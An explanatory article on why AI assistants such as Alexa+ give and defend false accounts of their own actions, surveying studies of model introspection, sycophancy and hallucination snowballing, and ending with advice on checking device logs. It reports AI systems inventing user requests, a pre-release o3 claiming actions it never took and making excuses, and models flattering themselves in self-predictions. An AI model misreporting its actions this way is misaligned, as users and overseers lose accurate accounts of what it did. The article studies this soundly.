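The researchers measured separately whether Gemma noticed an injected thought and whether it could name it. In one setting, Gemma reported an injection in 10.8% of trials and also named it correctly in 4.6%. After the researchers removed a pattern of activations associated with refusing requests, Gemma noticed 63.8% of injections and correctly named 24.1%, but it also reported an injection in 7.3% of the trials without one. Noticing and naming relied on largely separate mechanisms in different layers of the model.

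A model can therefore correctly report that something happened but invent what it was. Lindsey saw a related result after injecting random numbers that stood for no known concept. The model sometimes detected these too and said they were about a mirror, water or Pennsylvania, which Lindsey thought it had probably made up.

The ability also depends on how a company trains the model. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In another model, whose makers published intermediate versions, the ability was absent after training on sample answers and first appeared after later training on pairs of better and worse answers. A finding about one assistant may therefore not hold for another, even if both use similar language models.

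### Recognising its own words

Dwyer's coding agent wrote a request to deploy an article and then told him the message was his. At least some models can tell their own text from text written by others, which makes such a mistake harder to explain.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this through a model's certainty about the next token. The measure is entropy:

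H = −Σ p(w) × log p(w)

The sum runs over every possible next token w, and p(w) is the probability the model gives it. When one token is almost certain, H is close to 0. With ten equally likely tokens, it is about 2.3.

Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 while writing its own chat replies and 1.74 while reading ordinary web text. That comparison is not conclusive, since web text is less predictable anyway. The researchers therefore had five different models answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all the answers. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers than any other model's. The gap was largest in the biggest models and close to zero in the smallest. A version of Llama that had not been trained as an assistant showed no gap.

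A model can therefore process a text as its own without being asked who wrote it. When it is asked directly, it uses another mechanism. The researchers told Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but they wrote the start of its answer, "Haggis is", themselves. The model could often report that this opening was not its own. They then replaced the activations it had stored for the user's request with those for a request to describe haggis. The text stayed the same, but the model now identified the opening as its own. In four of the five subject areas tested, the probability that it would report an inserted opening fell below 1%.

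They could also create the opposite error. In all eight subject areas they tried, replacing the stored request made Llama disown answers it had chosen freely.

The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after Llama had finished its answer, just before it said who had written the opening. So the model determined authorship when asked, by comparing the answer with what it had stored about the request, rather than recording it while writing. Changing the part of its activations that tracks surprising words did not affect what it said about authorship, although that part does influence its certainty about the next token.

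This may help explain Dwyer's session. A model could react to a sentence as its own in one respect and still attribute it to the user when asked, because its answer draws on different information than its reaction does. But the researchers mostly used one older model and simple prompts. They did not test long agent sessions, in which the model's words alternate with files, tool results and automatic notices, and they say they do not know how recognition works there.

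Newer models also recognise inserted replies only some of the time. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, recognised 9% to 35% of inserted replies that opposed its preferences, with no false alarms.

### Reasons that do not match the cause

Recognising its own reply is easier for a model than explaining why it gave that reply. An explanation has to identify what produced the reply, and the model has learned many ready-made explanations in training that it could give instead.

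In a simple example from 2025, Anthropic found that a model could add two numbers one way and then describe the schoolbook method instead. Many textbooks and websites explain the schoolbook method, but none of them describes what happens inside a language model. The model probably learned to explain how people add numbers, and its description does that well. Lindsey also lists calculation among the internal processes that models can fail to describe accurately.

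The study most relevant to requests, *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether language models can tell when a user's suggestion has changed their answer. In a typical trial, the model received a factual question and an answer suggested by the user. It had to reply and end with a line naming any supplied information it had relied on, or "none".

To test whether the suggestion had mattered, the researchers asked the same question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer originally but gave it at most once in the four further attempts. They counted it as not influential if the model gave the suggested answer at least three times without the suggestion, or had not followed the suggestion originally. They dropped the remaining trials.

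Under this definition, a model's answer can match a user's suggestion without being caused by it. For example, a model asked for the capital of France would answer Paris whether or not the user suggested it. If the model credited the suggestion, its explanation would be false, even though the user did make the suggestion.

Nine of eleven leading models credited an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two, both from OpenAI, did so more often, but they also often credited suggestions that had not influenced them. GPT-5 mini credited the suggestion in 71% of the cases where it had mattered and 65% of those where it had not. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%.

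Zhou and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in a score called balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited)

A model that always credits the user, or never does, scores 0.50. GPT-5 mini scores (0.71 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.53, barely above chance. GPT-5.5 scores (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66, and none of the eleven models scored higher.

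Most of these models therefore failed to mention a user who had influenced them, which is the opposite of the error Alexa+ may have made in the light case, where it cited a user who had done nothing. GPT-5 mini came closer to that error because it tended to credit users for answers it would have given anyway, but every trial included a real suggestion for it to cite. Zhou and colleagues measured whether models misjudge the effect of something a user said, so their results are little help in estimating how often models invent the user's words.

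#### Training a model to name the influence

The researchers also tried to teach the skill. Their method, CREDIT, corrects only the final line of answers a model has already written. If the four attempts without the suggestion show that it influenced the answer, the line names the suggestion and adds that the model would not have given this answer otherwise. If not, the line reads "none". They then train the model on the corrected answers. The labels come from the model's own behaviour, so no human labelling is needed.

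In four open models, this training raised balanced accuracy from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. A model trained on the same lines in shuffled order stayed at chance, so the gain came from learning the right labels and not just the format. The trained models still got about one answer in six wrong, mostly by confusing agreement with influence.

These scores are a little less impressive given that a very simple rule, crediting the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion, scores between 0.76 and 0.89 without any self-knowledge. The rule does well because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. But when the model agrees with the user, the rule credits the user every time, so it can't distinguish influential suggestions from the others. CREDIT still could, which is better evidence that the models had learned something about their own behaviour.

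Training a model to admit the influence in its written reasoning did not have the same effect. One model trained this way scored 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in the answer the user would see. A voice assistant that reasons silently before speaking could have the same problem, giving an accurate explanation only in reasoning that the customer never hears.

Models trained on four sources (users, retrieved passages, tools and other AI systems) improved on all four and partly on new ones. Training on users' suggestions alone made a model worse at judging the other sources. This would be a serious drawback in a home, where the assistant has to distinguish a customer's request from the output of a sensor or program.

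### What a model predicts about itself

A model could give a wrong account of something it did because it has no record of the event. It might still know its general tendencies, just as a person who has forgotten last night may know that he always turns off the lights. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this knowledge by asking models to predict their own behaviour.

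Blandfort and Pawar used nine existing tests of behaviour and twelve model versions from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. One test measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The model had to predict these rates. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 if they are unrelated.

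| Who made the prediction, and from what | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself, from its measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, from the same measurements | 0.28 |
| The model itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model, from the same questions, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
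| Other models, answering the same questions about themselves | 0.35 |
| No model asked; the average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. A model predicted its own behaviour about as well when asked about AI agents in general, and other models' descriptions of themselves were at least as accurate a description of it as its own. The more advanced models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying how they themselves differed.

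In the test of how well the models did in different subjects, they mostly did badly in the same ones, so a general description of AI was bound to predict their results well and self-knowledge could add little. The models differed a great deal in other tests, but some of these involved long tasks of which the model saw only the beginning, which makes prediction hard for anyone. The results are therefore stronger evidence against special self-knowledge in short exchanges than in long ones.

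The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. Models predicted a rate of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the test of whether models give way to objections, Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of zero for every subject.

Nisbett and Wilson found something similar in people, who explained why they had preferred a pair of stockings or named a detergent by using a general theory of why anyone would. A voice assistant that assumed lights come on because somebody asks would be wrong when nobody had asked, which is when an owner has reason to question it.

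The comparison is limited because Blandfort and Pawar asked about future behaviour, not the cause of a past action. They also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the trained model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before training.

### What this means for a lamp

None of these studies tested a voice assistant. They used text, mostly in short conversations where the researchers knew everything the model had received. The models had partial access to their own processing, but how much varied too widely between tasks to give one answer for Alexa+. The same kind of system can almost always catch a false statement about its last choice, sometimes detect a change in its own processing, and still fail to mention the suggestion that determined its answer.

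The simplest ability would probably be the most useful for a voice assistant that controls a lamp: checking whether the context contains a request and who made it. The assistant could then answer "Did I ask for that?" without examining its own processing. Wu's results suggest that many models can reliably tell whether the context contains a request when the relevant text is present, but the coding transcripts show that models can be wrong about who made it.

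If a routine had turned on the lamp, the model could learn only that it had made no tool call, even with perfect access to its own processing.

A company that runs such an assistant could test it directly without much difficulty. Engineers could switch on lamps by spoken command, routine, app or wall switch, then ask the assistant why each one was on. They could vary whether the earlier conversation and the event log were in its context, and measure how often it cited a request that nobody made. No company appears to have published such a test.

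## Why a model keeps defending a false account

An explanation of why a model defends a false account also has to allow for the times it backs down. Alexa+ took back several false statements in Pogue's filmed test, but in the light case it kept insisting on the made-up request despite repeated denials and a failed search of its log. Lindsey saw both outcomes in one experiment, where Claude stuck to one invented reason and withdrew another.

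Researchers have suggested four causes that could lead a model to keep defending a false account. Several could operate at once, and nobody seems to have tested them on a voice assistant.

### The claim is still in the context

A model continues whatever is in its context, so once the assistant has said that the user asked for the light, its later replies are more likely to agree with that claim.

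*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions that a model can't reliably answer without working them out, such as whether a certain number is prime. In over 95% of cases, the models answered yes or no in the first token. When this guess was wrong, they justified it with an invented fact. For instance, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

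The researchers then opened a new conversation and asked about the supporting claim by itself, for example whether 9,677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models could usually identify these claims as false, but had made them anyway to fit an answer they had already given. Zhang and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing. Telling the models to reason step by step before answering sharply reduced the number of wrong answers, but a mistake in an early step could still lead to more false claims in later steps.

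Both models are now obsolete, and the researchers chose questions to force a bad guess. The snowballing also happened within one reply, whereas Alexa+ repeated its claim over several.

Later work has found related effects from one turn to the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that the more errors researchers put into the record of a model's earlier turns in a long task, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were no less prone to this, at least among those that don't reason in writing before answering.

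*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares how models respond when they can see their previous replies with how they respond when they can see only the user's messages. In some examples, including ones from GPT-5.2, an error in one reply carried over into the next only when the model could see the earlier reply. The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how often this happens. Habits of style carried over in the same way, which might be why Marslauncher had to tell Alexa+ twice to stop being sarcastic.

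Telling the model that the earlier text is wrong may not help. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that models shown a failed attempt at a problem, labeled as incorrect, generally still made errors with a similar structure. A user who objects that nobody asked for the light is also marking the earlier text as wrong. The comparison is loose, though, because the models in the experiments were solving a problem again and had no reason to defend the failed attempt.

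According to *Pigeonholing* (2026), the more wrong answers there are in a model's context, the more likely the model is to repeat them, even if the researchers picked those answers at random. An assistant that has given the same false account three times could therefore be harder to correct than one that has given it once.

### The model sees the claim as its own

The source of an earlier claim matters as well as its presence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by removing the model's knowledge of what it had just answered, which would be impossible with people.

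The experiment had three steps:

1. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers.
2. A second message either displayed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also passed on advice from another model, which agreed, disagreed or was blank. The message stated how often this adviser was right, from 50% to 100% of the time. The adviser did not exist.
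3. The model gave a final answer.

The main results come from Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, which answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 combinations of conditions.

| Share of trials in which the model changed its answer | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice together | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All kinds of advice, with the first answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

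The model was much less likely to change its first answer when that answer was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed it. Its confidence also rose by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it had received no new information about the city.

The last row of the table is the most useful for the light case. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another system. If a claim influenced the model only by being in the context, its source should have made no difference.

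Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the model was just copying its first answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, which it could always answer correctly, and displayed the wrong answer as its own. The model corrected the answer 74.5% of the time, so it was clearly rereading the question. In another test, they invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the context so that the model could look up the answers. The bias toward its first answer was about as strong as before. A model may therefore still favor its own earlier answer over a record in the context, particularly if the relevant entry is hard to find.

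The researchers found the same bias in GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models, but all the models they tested are old by now.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave a model a false statement such as "5 × 16 = 96", changed the label on its source, and told the model to check the work each time. In some trials they put the statement into the model's own written reasoning. In others they presented the same statement as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in a stored memory.

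Models rejected a false statement far more often when it was labeled as coming from a user or from memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected false arithmetic in its own reasoning, but did so in 60% of trials when the arithmetic was labeled as a user's and in 87% when it was labeled as memory. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 53% to 93% with either label. The best label raised the rate significantly in ten of twelve combinations of model and task, though each combination had only 30 trials per condition.

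Part of this improvement came from the relabelled statement being easier to notice, because it was a second copy set apart from the rest of the text. In one model, Chen and colleagues found that setting the copy apart without giving it a new role also helped, and that adding the role label helped further.

The count also included only explicit rejections, and the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning that the earlier statement was wrong. A voice assistant might likewise process the evidence correctly at some level and still not give the user the retraction they need to hear.

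A typical harness would label "You asked me to" as the assistant's as soon as the assistant said it. Both studies suggest that the model would then examine the sentence less critically than if it had come from a log. This would hold even if the router sent the next question to a different model, because that model would receive the sentence under the assistant's label, with nothing to show that another model had written it.

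### Training can reward a guess

An assistant that doesn't know why a lamp came on could simply admit it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of developing models discourages this. Most of the standard tests on which companies compare their models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the chance that a guess is right, the expected scores are:

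guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

If a benchmark gives no credit for admitting ignorance, a model scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. A company that picks the highest-scoring model will tend to pick one that guesses.

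"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares a model's false answers to a student's bluffs in an exam, and notes that bluffs are often very specific. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The time Alexa+ cited, 8:38 PM, could be the same kind of bluff.

A different scoring rule would remove the incentive to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know. Answering raises its expected score only when it is more than 90% sure.

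Giving a model access to records does not by itself change the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual grading rule still rewards a guess when a search turns up nothing conclusive. Alexa+ was in roughly that position after searching its activity log.

This theory explains the first false claim better than the defence of it. If a test let a model answer again after an objection, the same scoring rule would reward whichever answer then seemed more likely, often a new one. The argument also rests on mathematics and a survey of benchmarks. The researchers did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules to see whether one gave fewer unsupported answers. Amazon has not said how it scores Alexa+ when the assistant answers "I don't know".

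### The reasons are no longer there

The software may delete a model's written reasoning before the next turn, which leaves the model with a result but no record of how it was produced.

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), by the research organisation Transluce, describes an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken, such as running code on a laptop. When users pressed it about these claims, it made excuses. Transluce suggested that the deletion of the model's earlier reasoning might be one cause.

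The o3 case resembles the light case more closely than the quiz experiments do, because o3 both gave a false account of an action and defended it. But the missing reasoning explains only why o3 lacked an answer, not why it made an excuse instead of saying it had no record of how it reached the result. Either the earlier claim in the context or a habit of guessing could have made the excuse more likely.

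The Claude Code bug of spring 2026 kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, so it is a rough test of the same idea. According to Anthropic, the bug could delete even the current turn's reasoning if the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool. The agent then worked "increasingly without memory of why" it had made its choices.

Anthropic mentions no complaints about invented explanations, so a model does not seem to defend a false story just because it has lost its reasons. This is weak evidence, because the company was investigating poor coding and may not have asked about explanations. Users of a coding agent also have less need to ask why it did something when they can read the commands.

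Kumaran and colleagues found that a model changed its answer much more readily when it could no longer see that answer. This suggests that a harness that deletes both the reasons and the claim might produce an assistant that is vague but easy to correct. If the harness deletes only the reasons, the model still has a claim to defend but has lost anything that might have shown the claim was a guess.

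### Most models give way too easily

All four causes would make an assistant stubborn, but language models are better known for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that Laban and colleagues found that just asking "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers, averaged across ten models and seven tasks. Sharma and colleagues traced such reversals to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones.

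The 46% figure is older, but the problem persists. In Wu's recent test, the typical model gave up its real choice in about 91% of trials under explicit pressure. If Alexa+ behaved like these models, it would probably have apologised to Marslauncher at once, whether or not anyone had asked for the light.

Models are even more willing to accept a correction that comes with the true answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. In 603 sessions, Lee then told the model who had written each answer and asked it to explain its choices. Only 4 of the 603 explanations matched a pattern of blaming something external, such as calling the text misleading or standing by the original reasoning. Three came from DeepSeek V4 and one from GPT-5.6 Sol.

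In some of the 603 sessions, the model made no mistake and so had nothing to excuse. Of the 219 sessions in which the models received no background information, 136 contained at least one mistake. But even if only 200 of all the sessions had contained one, four would be just 2%. A more serious weakness is that Lee searched for certain wordings, which could miss a subtle excuse. All the sessions also used the same three short texts.

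Admitting a mistake does not show that the model understands it. DeepSeek V4 thanked the user at the start of 108 of its 114 explanations and used a word such as "stereotype" in 68, often apparently to describe its own reasoning. But when the six models received only the three texts, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. Its apologies may have been as habitual as another model's excuses.

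### When a model holds firm

Kumaran and colleagues found stubbornness and excessive doubt in the same model, and their data show what separates the two. One way to see this is to compare the model with an ideal reasoner, who would update the odds that a claim is true according to Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

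Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to its answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The adviser would disagree 30% of the time if the answer were right and 70% of the time if it were wrong, so the new odds are 4 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.7 to 1. An ideal reasoner would lower its confidence to 63% and keep the original answer.

Gemma behaved differently when its first answer was hidden. With that adviser, it switched answers more than half the time unless its confidence had been above 0.96. If its confidence had been below 0.77, it usually switched even when the adviser was only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have.

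When the first answer was visible, the model still overreacted to opposing advice, but seeing its own answer also boosted its confidence, so the two errors almost cancelled out. Its final confidence was on average only 0.09 too high, compared with 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden. A model can therefore look reasonably firm because it has two opposing errors, and a small change in the situation could make it too stubborn or too easily swayed.

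*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested eleven leading models and found that pressure had an effect several times larger on questions where the model was close to changing its answer even without pressure. But in the models most prone to giving way, about half of the total effect came from questions they otherwise answered with certainty.

The models that gave way most to an opposing opinion were not generally those that gave way most to a simple challenge, so it is misleading to call a model stubborn or sycophantic without saying how it was challenged. When the researchers planted a justification next to a model's answer, the model was less likely to change that answer if nobody objected, but the justification gave less protection against an objection. An invented reason such as "you asked me at 8:38" might therefore keep a model consistent without making it immune to pressure.

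Repeated objections normally make a model more likely to give in to the user. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three models gave up correct answers more often when a user repeated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once. Marslauncher also objected more than once, but this apparently didn't make Alexa+ more likely to give in. One difference may be that Alexa+ answered each objection by defending its claim, which added another supporting statement to the context.

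The conditions in the light case pointed in both directions:

| Condition | What it usually favours | Light case |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees its earlier answer as its own | Holding firm | Probably present |
| The context contains the claim several times | Holding firm | Present after the first defence |
| The model was very confident from the start | Holding firm | Unknown |
| The user keeps objecting | Giving way | Present |
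| The user supplies the true answer | Giving way | Absent |
| The model can easily check its answer again | Giving way if it was wrong | Depends on what its log search could find |

Marslauncher could say that nobody had asked for the light, but not what had switched it on. The model in Lee's study could replace its wrong answer with the right one, but Alexa+ had no right answer to switch to. To drop its account, it would have had to leave the question unanswered, and Kalai and colleagues think training discourages that kind of reply.

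There is also a risk in curing sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between two reasons why a model might change its answer:

- Unsupported yielding means giving up a correct answer after the user objects without offering new information.
- Rational updating means correcting a wrong answer after the user provides relevant evidence.

Training an assistant to resist false corrections can also make it resist true ones. A company that trains its assistant not to give in when users wrongly dispute its arithmetic could end up with one that dismisses an owner's accurate account of the evening. Nobody has shown that this happened with Alexa+.

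A user's denial that they spoke is evidence in itself, because the user was there. It differs from an objection to a well-known fact, such as the capital of France, which adds almost nothing to what the model knows. A model that has learned to treat every bare objection as mere pressure would ignore the evidence in the user's denial.

### How an empty log can seem to support the claim

The light case can show how these causes might work together. Amazon has not published the context from which Alexa+ wrote its replies, so this reconstruction follows the published course of the conversation, but the standing instructions, the search and the form of the result are assumptions. It also assumes that nobody had asked for the light.

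| Entry | Label | Reconstructed content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | The assistant should be helpful and show some personality. It can search an activity log. |
| 2 | User | Asks why the assistant turned on the light. |
| 3 | Assistant | Replies that the user asked for it. |
| 4 | User | Objects that nobody did. |
| 5 | Assistant | Jokes that everyone's memory is selective and repeats the claim. |
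| 6 | User | Asks it to play back the request. |
| 7 | Assistant | Calls the function that searches the log for recent voice commands. |
| 8 | Tool result | No entries found. |

In its next reply, the model can take entry 8 as a sign that there was no request, but then it has to contradict entries 3 and 5, which are both labeled as its own. It can also reconcile all the entries by assuming that the user made the request and then forgot, and that the command is missing from the log.

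The second reading is not absurd. Entry 8 does not specify which period the search covered, whether typed requests would appear or how quickly the log receives new commands. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Assume, with made-up numbers, that the model begins 90% sure that the user asked, or odds of 9 to 1. If nobody asked, the search is certain to find nothing. If somebody did ask, the chance of finding nothing depends on the quality of the search:

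| Chance that the search misses a real request | New odds | Remaining probability that the user asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 (a nearly complete log) | 9 × 0.02 = 0.18 | 15% |
| 1 in 2 (only the last few minutes) | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 | 82% |

If a search of a nearly complete log finds no matching command, the model should abandon its claim that someone gave one. An empty result from a narrow search is very weak evidence against the claim. If the harness doesn't show how much the search covered, the model can choose the interpretation that fits what it has already said.

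The starting figure of 90% is also doubtful. In this reconstruction, the only record of a request is in the assistant's own replies. Entry 2 shows that the user thinks the assistant turned on the light, but not that anybody told it to. If the model's confidence comes mainly from having already made the claim twice, the model is using its own words as evidence.

Even on these generous assumptions, the denial in entry 4 should have been decisive. Suppose that one in twenty people who asked for a light later denies it, and that everyone who did not ask denies it. The denial then lowers the odds that the user asked from 4.5, the figure after the narrow search, to 4.5 × 0.05 = 0.225, which is a probability of about 18%. This assumes that a forgotten request is no more likely than any other to be missing from the log.

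The model's claim can be true only if the user forgot the command and the log also failed. Either is believable alone, but both together are unlikely. This is easy to overlook in a conversation because the objections arrive one at a time. The joke in entry 5 has already explained away the user's denial when the search result comes in, so the reply only has to explain the log.

No entry in the reconstruction contains the time 8:38 PM, which Alexa+ later cited. The real context may have contained a request with that time, or it may have contained a status report showing when the lamp came on. In the second case, the model could have attached the real time from the report to a request that never happened.

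## Checking the account against the log, and tested remedies

Someone whose lamp has come on unprompted can learn more from the records that ordinary software keeps than from the assistant's own explanation, which is hard to trust. It makes sense to check those records first, then ask the household, and question the assistant last. Asking it early can do harm, because a false answer stays in the context and the model may go on to defend it.

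### Where to look, and in what order

Amazon and Google both let customers see what people said to the assistant and, separately, what their devices did. According to help pages such as Amazon's *Review Your Alexa History* and Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, the records are in these places:

| Record | Where to find it | How far back it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa's voice history | Alexa app: More, Alexa Privacy, Review Alexa History | Until the customer deletes it, or 3 or 18 months with automatic deletion |
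| Alexa's device history | Alexa app: More, Alexa Privacy, Smart Home Device History | 30 days in the app, longer on request |
| Alexa's automatic actions | Alexa app: More, Settings, Hunches | Current settings only |
| Gemini's Home History | Google Home app: Home settings, Privacy, Home History | 18 months, unless the customer changes it |
| Google's device activity | Google Home app: Activity | Google states no limit |

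Menus move around, though. Pogue found his Alexa history under Chats, so a missing button does not mean a missing record.

The first thing to check is the voice history, where the recording matters more than the transcript. Amazon lets customers filter the list by date, device or profile. It is better to filter only by date at first, because the request may have reached an Echo in another room or appear under someone else's profile. The owner should look for remarks as well as commands, since Alexa+ can act on a comment, such as one about the dark. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the audio begins a fraction of a second before the wake word, so a listener can often hear what activated the device.

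A transcript without a recording doesn't prove that the system made up the request, because Amazon deletes the audio of some genuine requests. If a customer speaks into the chat window on Alexa.com, Amazon transcribes the speech, deletes the audio and treats the transcript like a typed request. It also deletes the audio of voice requests in its shopping app but keeps the transcripts.

Google saves Gemini for Home requests when Home History is on and the user has enabled Voice Match, which recognises people by their voices. An empty history page may only mean that one of these settings was off. Google describes the saved items as queries and does not mention audio playback. Without a recording, a user would have trouble telling a misheard command from a real one.

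The next step is to check the device history, mainly because it can show when the lamp changed. If it came on at 8:38, the owner can look for speech at 8:38, a routine set for that time, or other devices that changed in the same minute. Google shows activity from other companies' lights only to customers who pay for Google Home Premium, so everyone else has to try the lamp maker's app. Alexa's history has gaps too, because it depends on reports from the maker's software. Amazon tells makers to resend a report up to three times after certain errors, but if every attempt fails, the history may be missing a change.

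The third check covers routines and hunches. Automatic actions based on hunches can turn lights on as well as off when customers are away or asleep, according to Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*. Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches* describes separate settings for lights, plugs and groups. These settings show only what could have switched on the lamp, so the time from the device history is still needed to link a setting to the event. If a sound triggered the routine, the history of detected sounds may also help. BGR's *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On* lists that history among the records on Amazon's privacy dashboard.

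After that, the owner can check the lamp maker's app and any other assistant linked to the lamp, and ask the rest of the household. People forget routines they set up months ago and requests they made, so "it wasn't me" is useful but not decisive evidence.

It is worth asking the assistant only after that, preferably in a new conversation and with a question that doesn't assume the answer. "Is there a request for the bedroom light this evening?" is better than "Why did you turn on the light?" If the reply gives a time or quotes a command, the owner can use it as a lead and look for that entry in the log. The assistant adds no evidence by repeating its reply more firmly.

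If the cause is still unknown, the customer can say "Alexa, report an issue". Amazon then keeps a copy of the transcripts and other information related to the report, even if the customer later deletes the history. Its engineers may be able to see records that the app does not show.

### What an empty history is worth

These checks rarely give certainty, but an owner can estimate how much each result should count. In an example with made-up numbers, the owner thinks before checking that there is a 50% chance that someone spoke to the assistant, a 20% chance that it misheard a sound, a 25% chance that a routine or another app was responsible, and a 5% chance that the model acted unprompted.

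If someone spoke or the system misheard a sound, there is a 5% chance that the voice history is empty anyway. With the other two causes, the chance is 95%, because an unrelated entry may happen to fit the time. The updated probability of each cause is:

new probability = old probability × chance of an empty history with that cause ÷ sum of these products for all causes

| Cause | Before | Chance of an empty history | Product | After finding it empty |
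|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone spoke | 50% | 5% | 0.0250 | 8% |
| The system misheard a sound | 20% | 5% | 0.0100 | 3% |
| A routine or another app | 25% | 95% | 0.2375 | 74% |
| The model acted unprompted | 5% | 95% | 0.0475 | 15% |

The products add up to 0.32. A real request has gone from the most likely explanation to an unlikely one. The chance that the model acted by itself has roughly tripled, but so has the chance that a routine or another app was responsible, because an empty history fits both causes equally well. A routine or another app is still five times as likely as the model acting by itself, so the increase alone is not a good reason for the owner to blame the AI.

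To tell these causes apart, the owner can next search the routines, hunches and other apps. Suppose the search finds nothing, and that such a search misses the real cause one time in five. The product for a routine or another app then falls to 0.2375 × 0.2 = 0.0475, the same as for the model. Each now has a probability of about 37%, and the probability that someone spoke rises to 19%. Even after two careful searches, the model is less likely than not to be the cause.

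Now the assistant says, "You asked me to." This is no evidence about the lamp if the assistant would say it whatever the cause, because the owner then multiplies every product by 1 and no probability changes. The same is true if it would say so 60% of the time with every cause, because the 0.6 cancels out.

The assistant's explanation, "you asked me to", would be some evidence of a request if the assistant gave it less often when there had been none. If it always gave this explanation when it had heard something, and only one time in twenty otherwise, the explanation would raise the chance that someone spoke from the table's 8%, before the routines are searched, to 51%. That would almost exactly undo the effect of the empty history. The value of the explanation therefore depends on how often the assistant gives it falsely, and no company has published that rate.

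The history can be equally uninformative. If a household deletes all recordings and transcripts immediately, the history will be empty whatever the cause, so finding it empty doesn't help identify the cause.

### Answers from a record

The most direct remedy for builders is to answer "why?" from a log instead of letting the model generate a reason. Amazon tried this with the older Alexa. Digital Trends (2019) reported that on September 25, 2019, the company launched "Alexa, tell me what you heard", which reads back the latest voice request. It also announced "Alexa, why did you do that?", which would explain how Alexa arrived at its response to that request.

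T3, a technology magazine, described the older Alexa as repeating what it had heard the user say, correctly or not. This works well for a misheard command. If Alexa switches on a lamp by mistake, the owner hears the command that Alexa acted on, knows that nobody gave it, and can consider whether the television was the source.

Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Tell You Why Something Just Happened* still tells customers to ask "Why did you do that?" or "What just happened?" According to the page, Alexa then gives a short explanation covering recent voice requests, Bluetooth connections and routine triggers, among other things. So the feature can, in principle, attribute an action to a routine.

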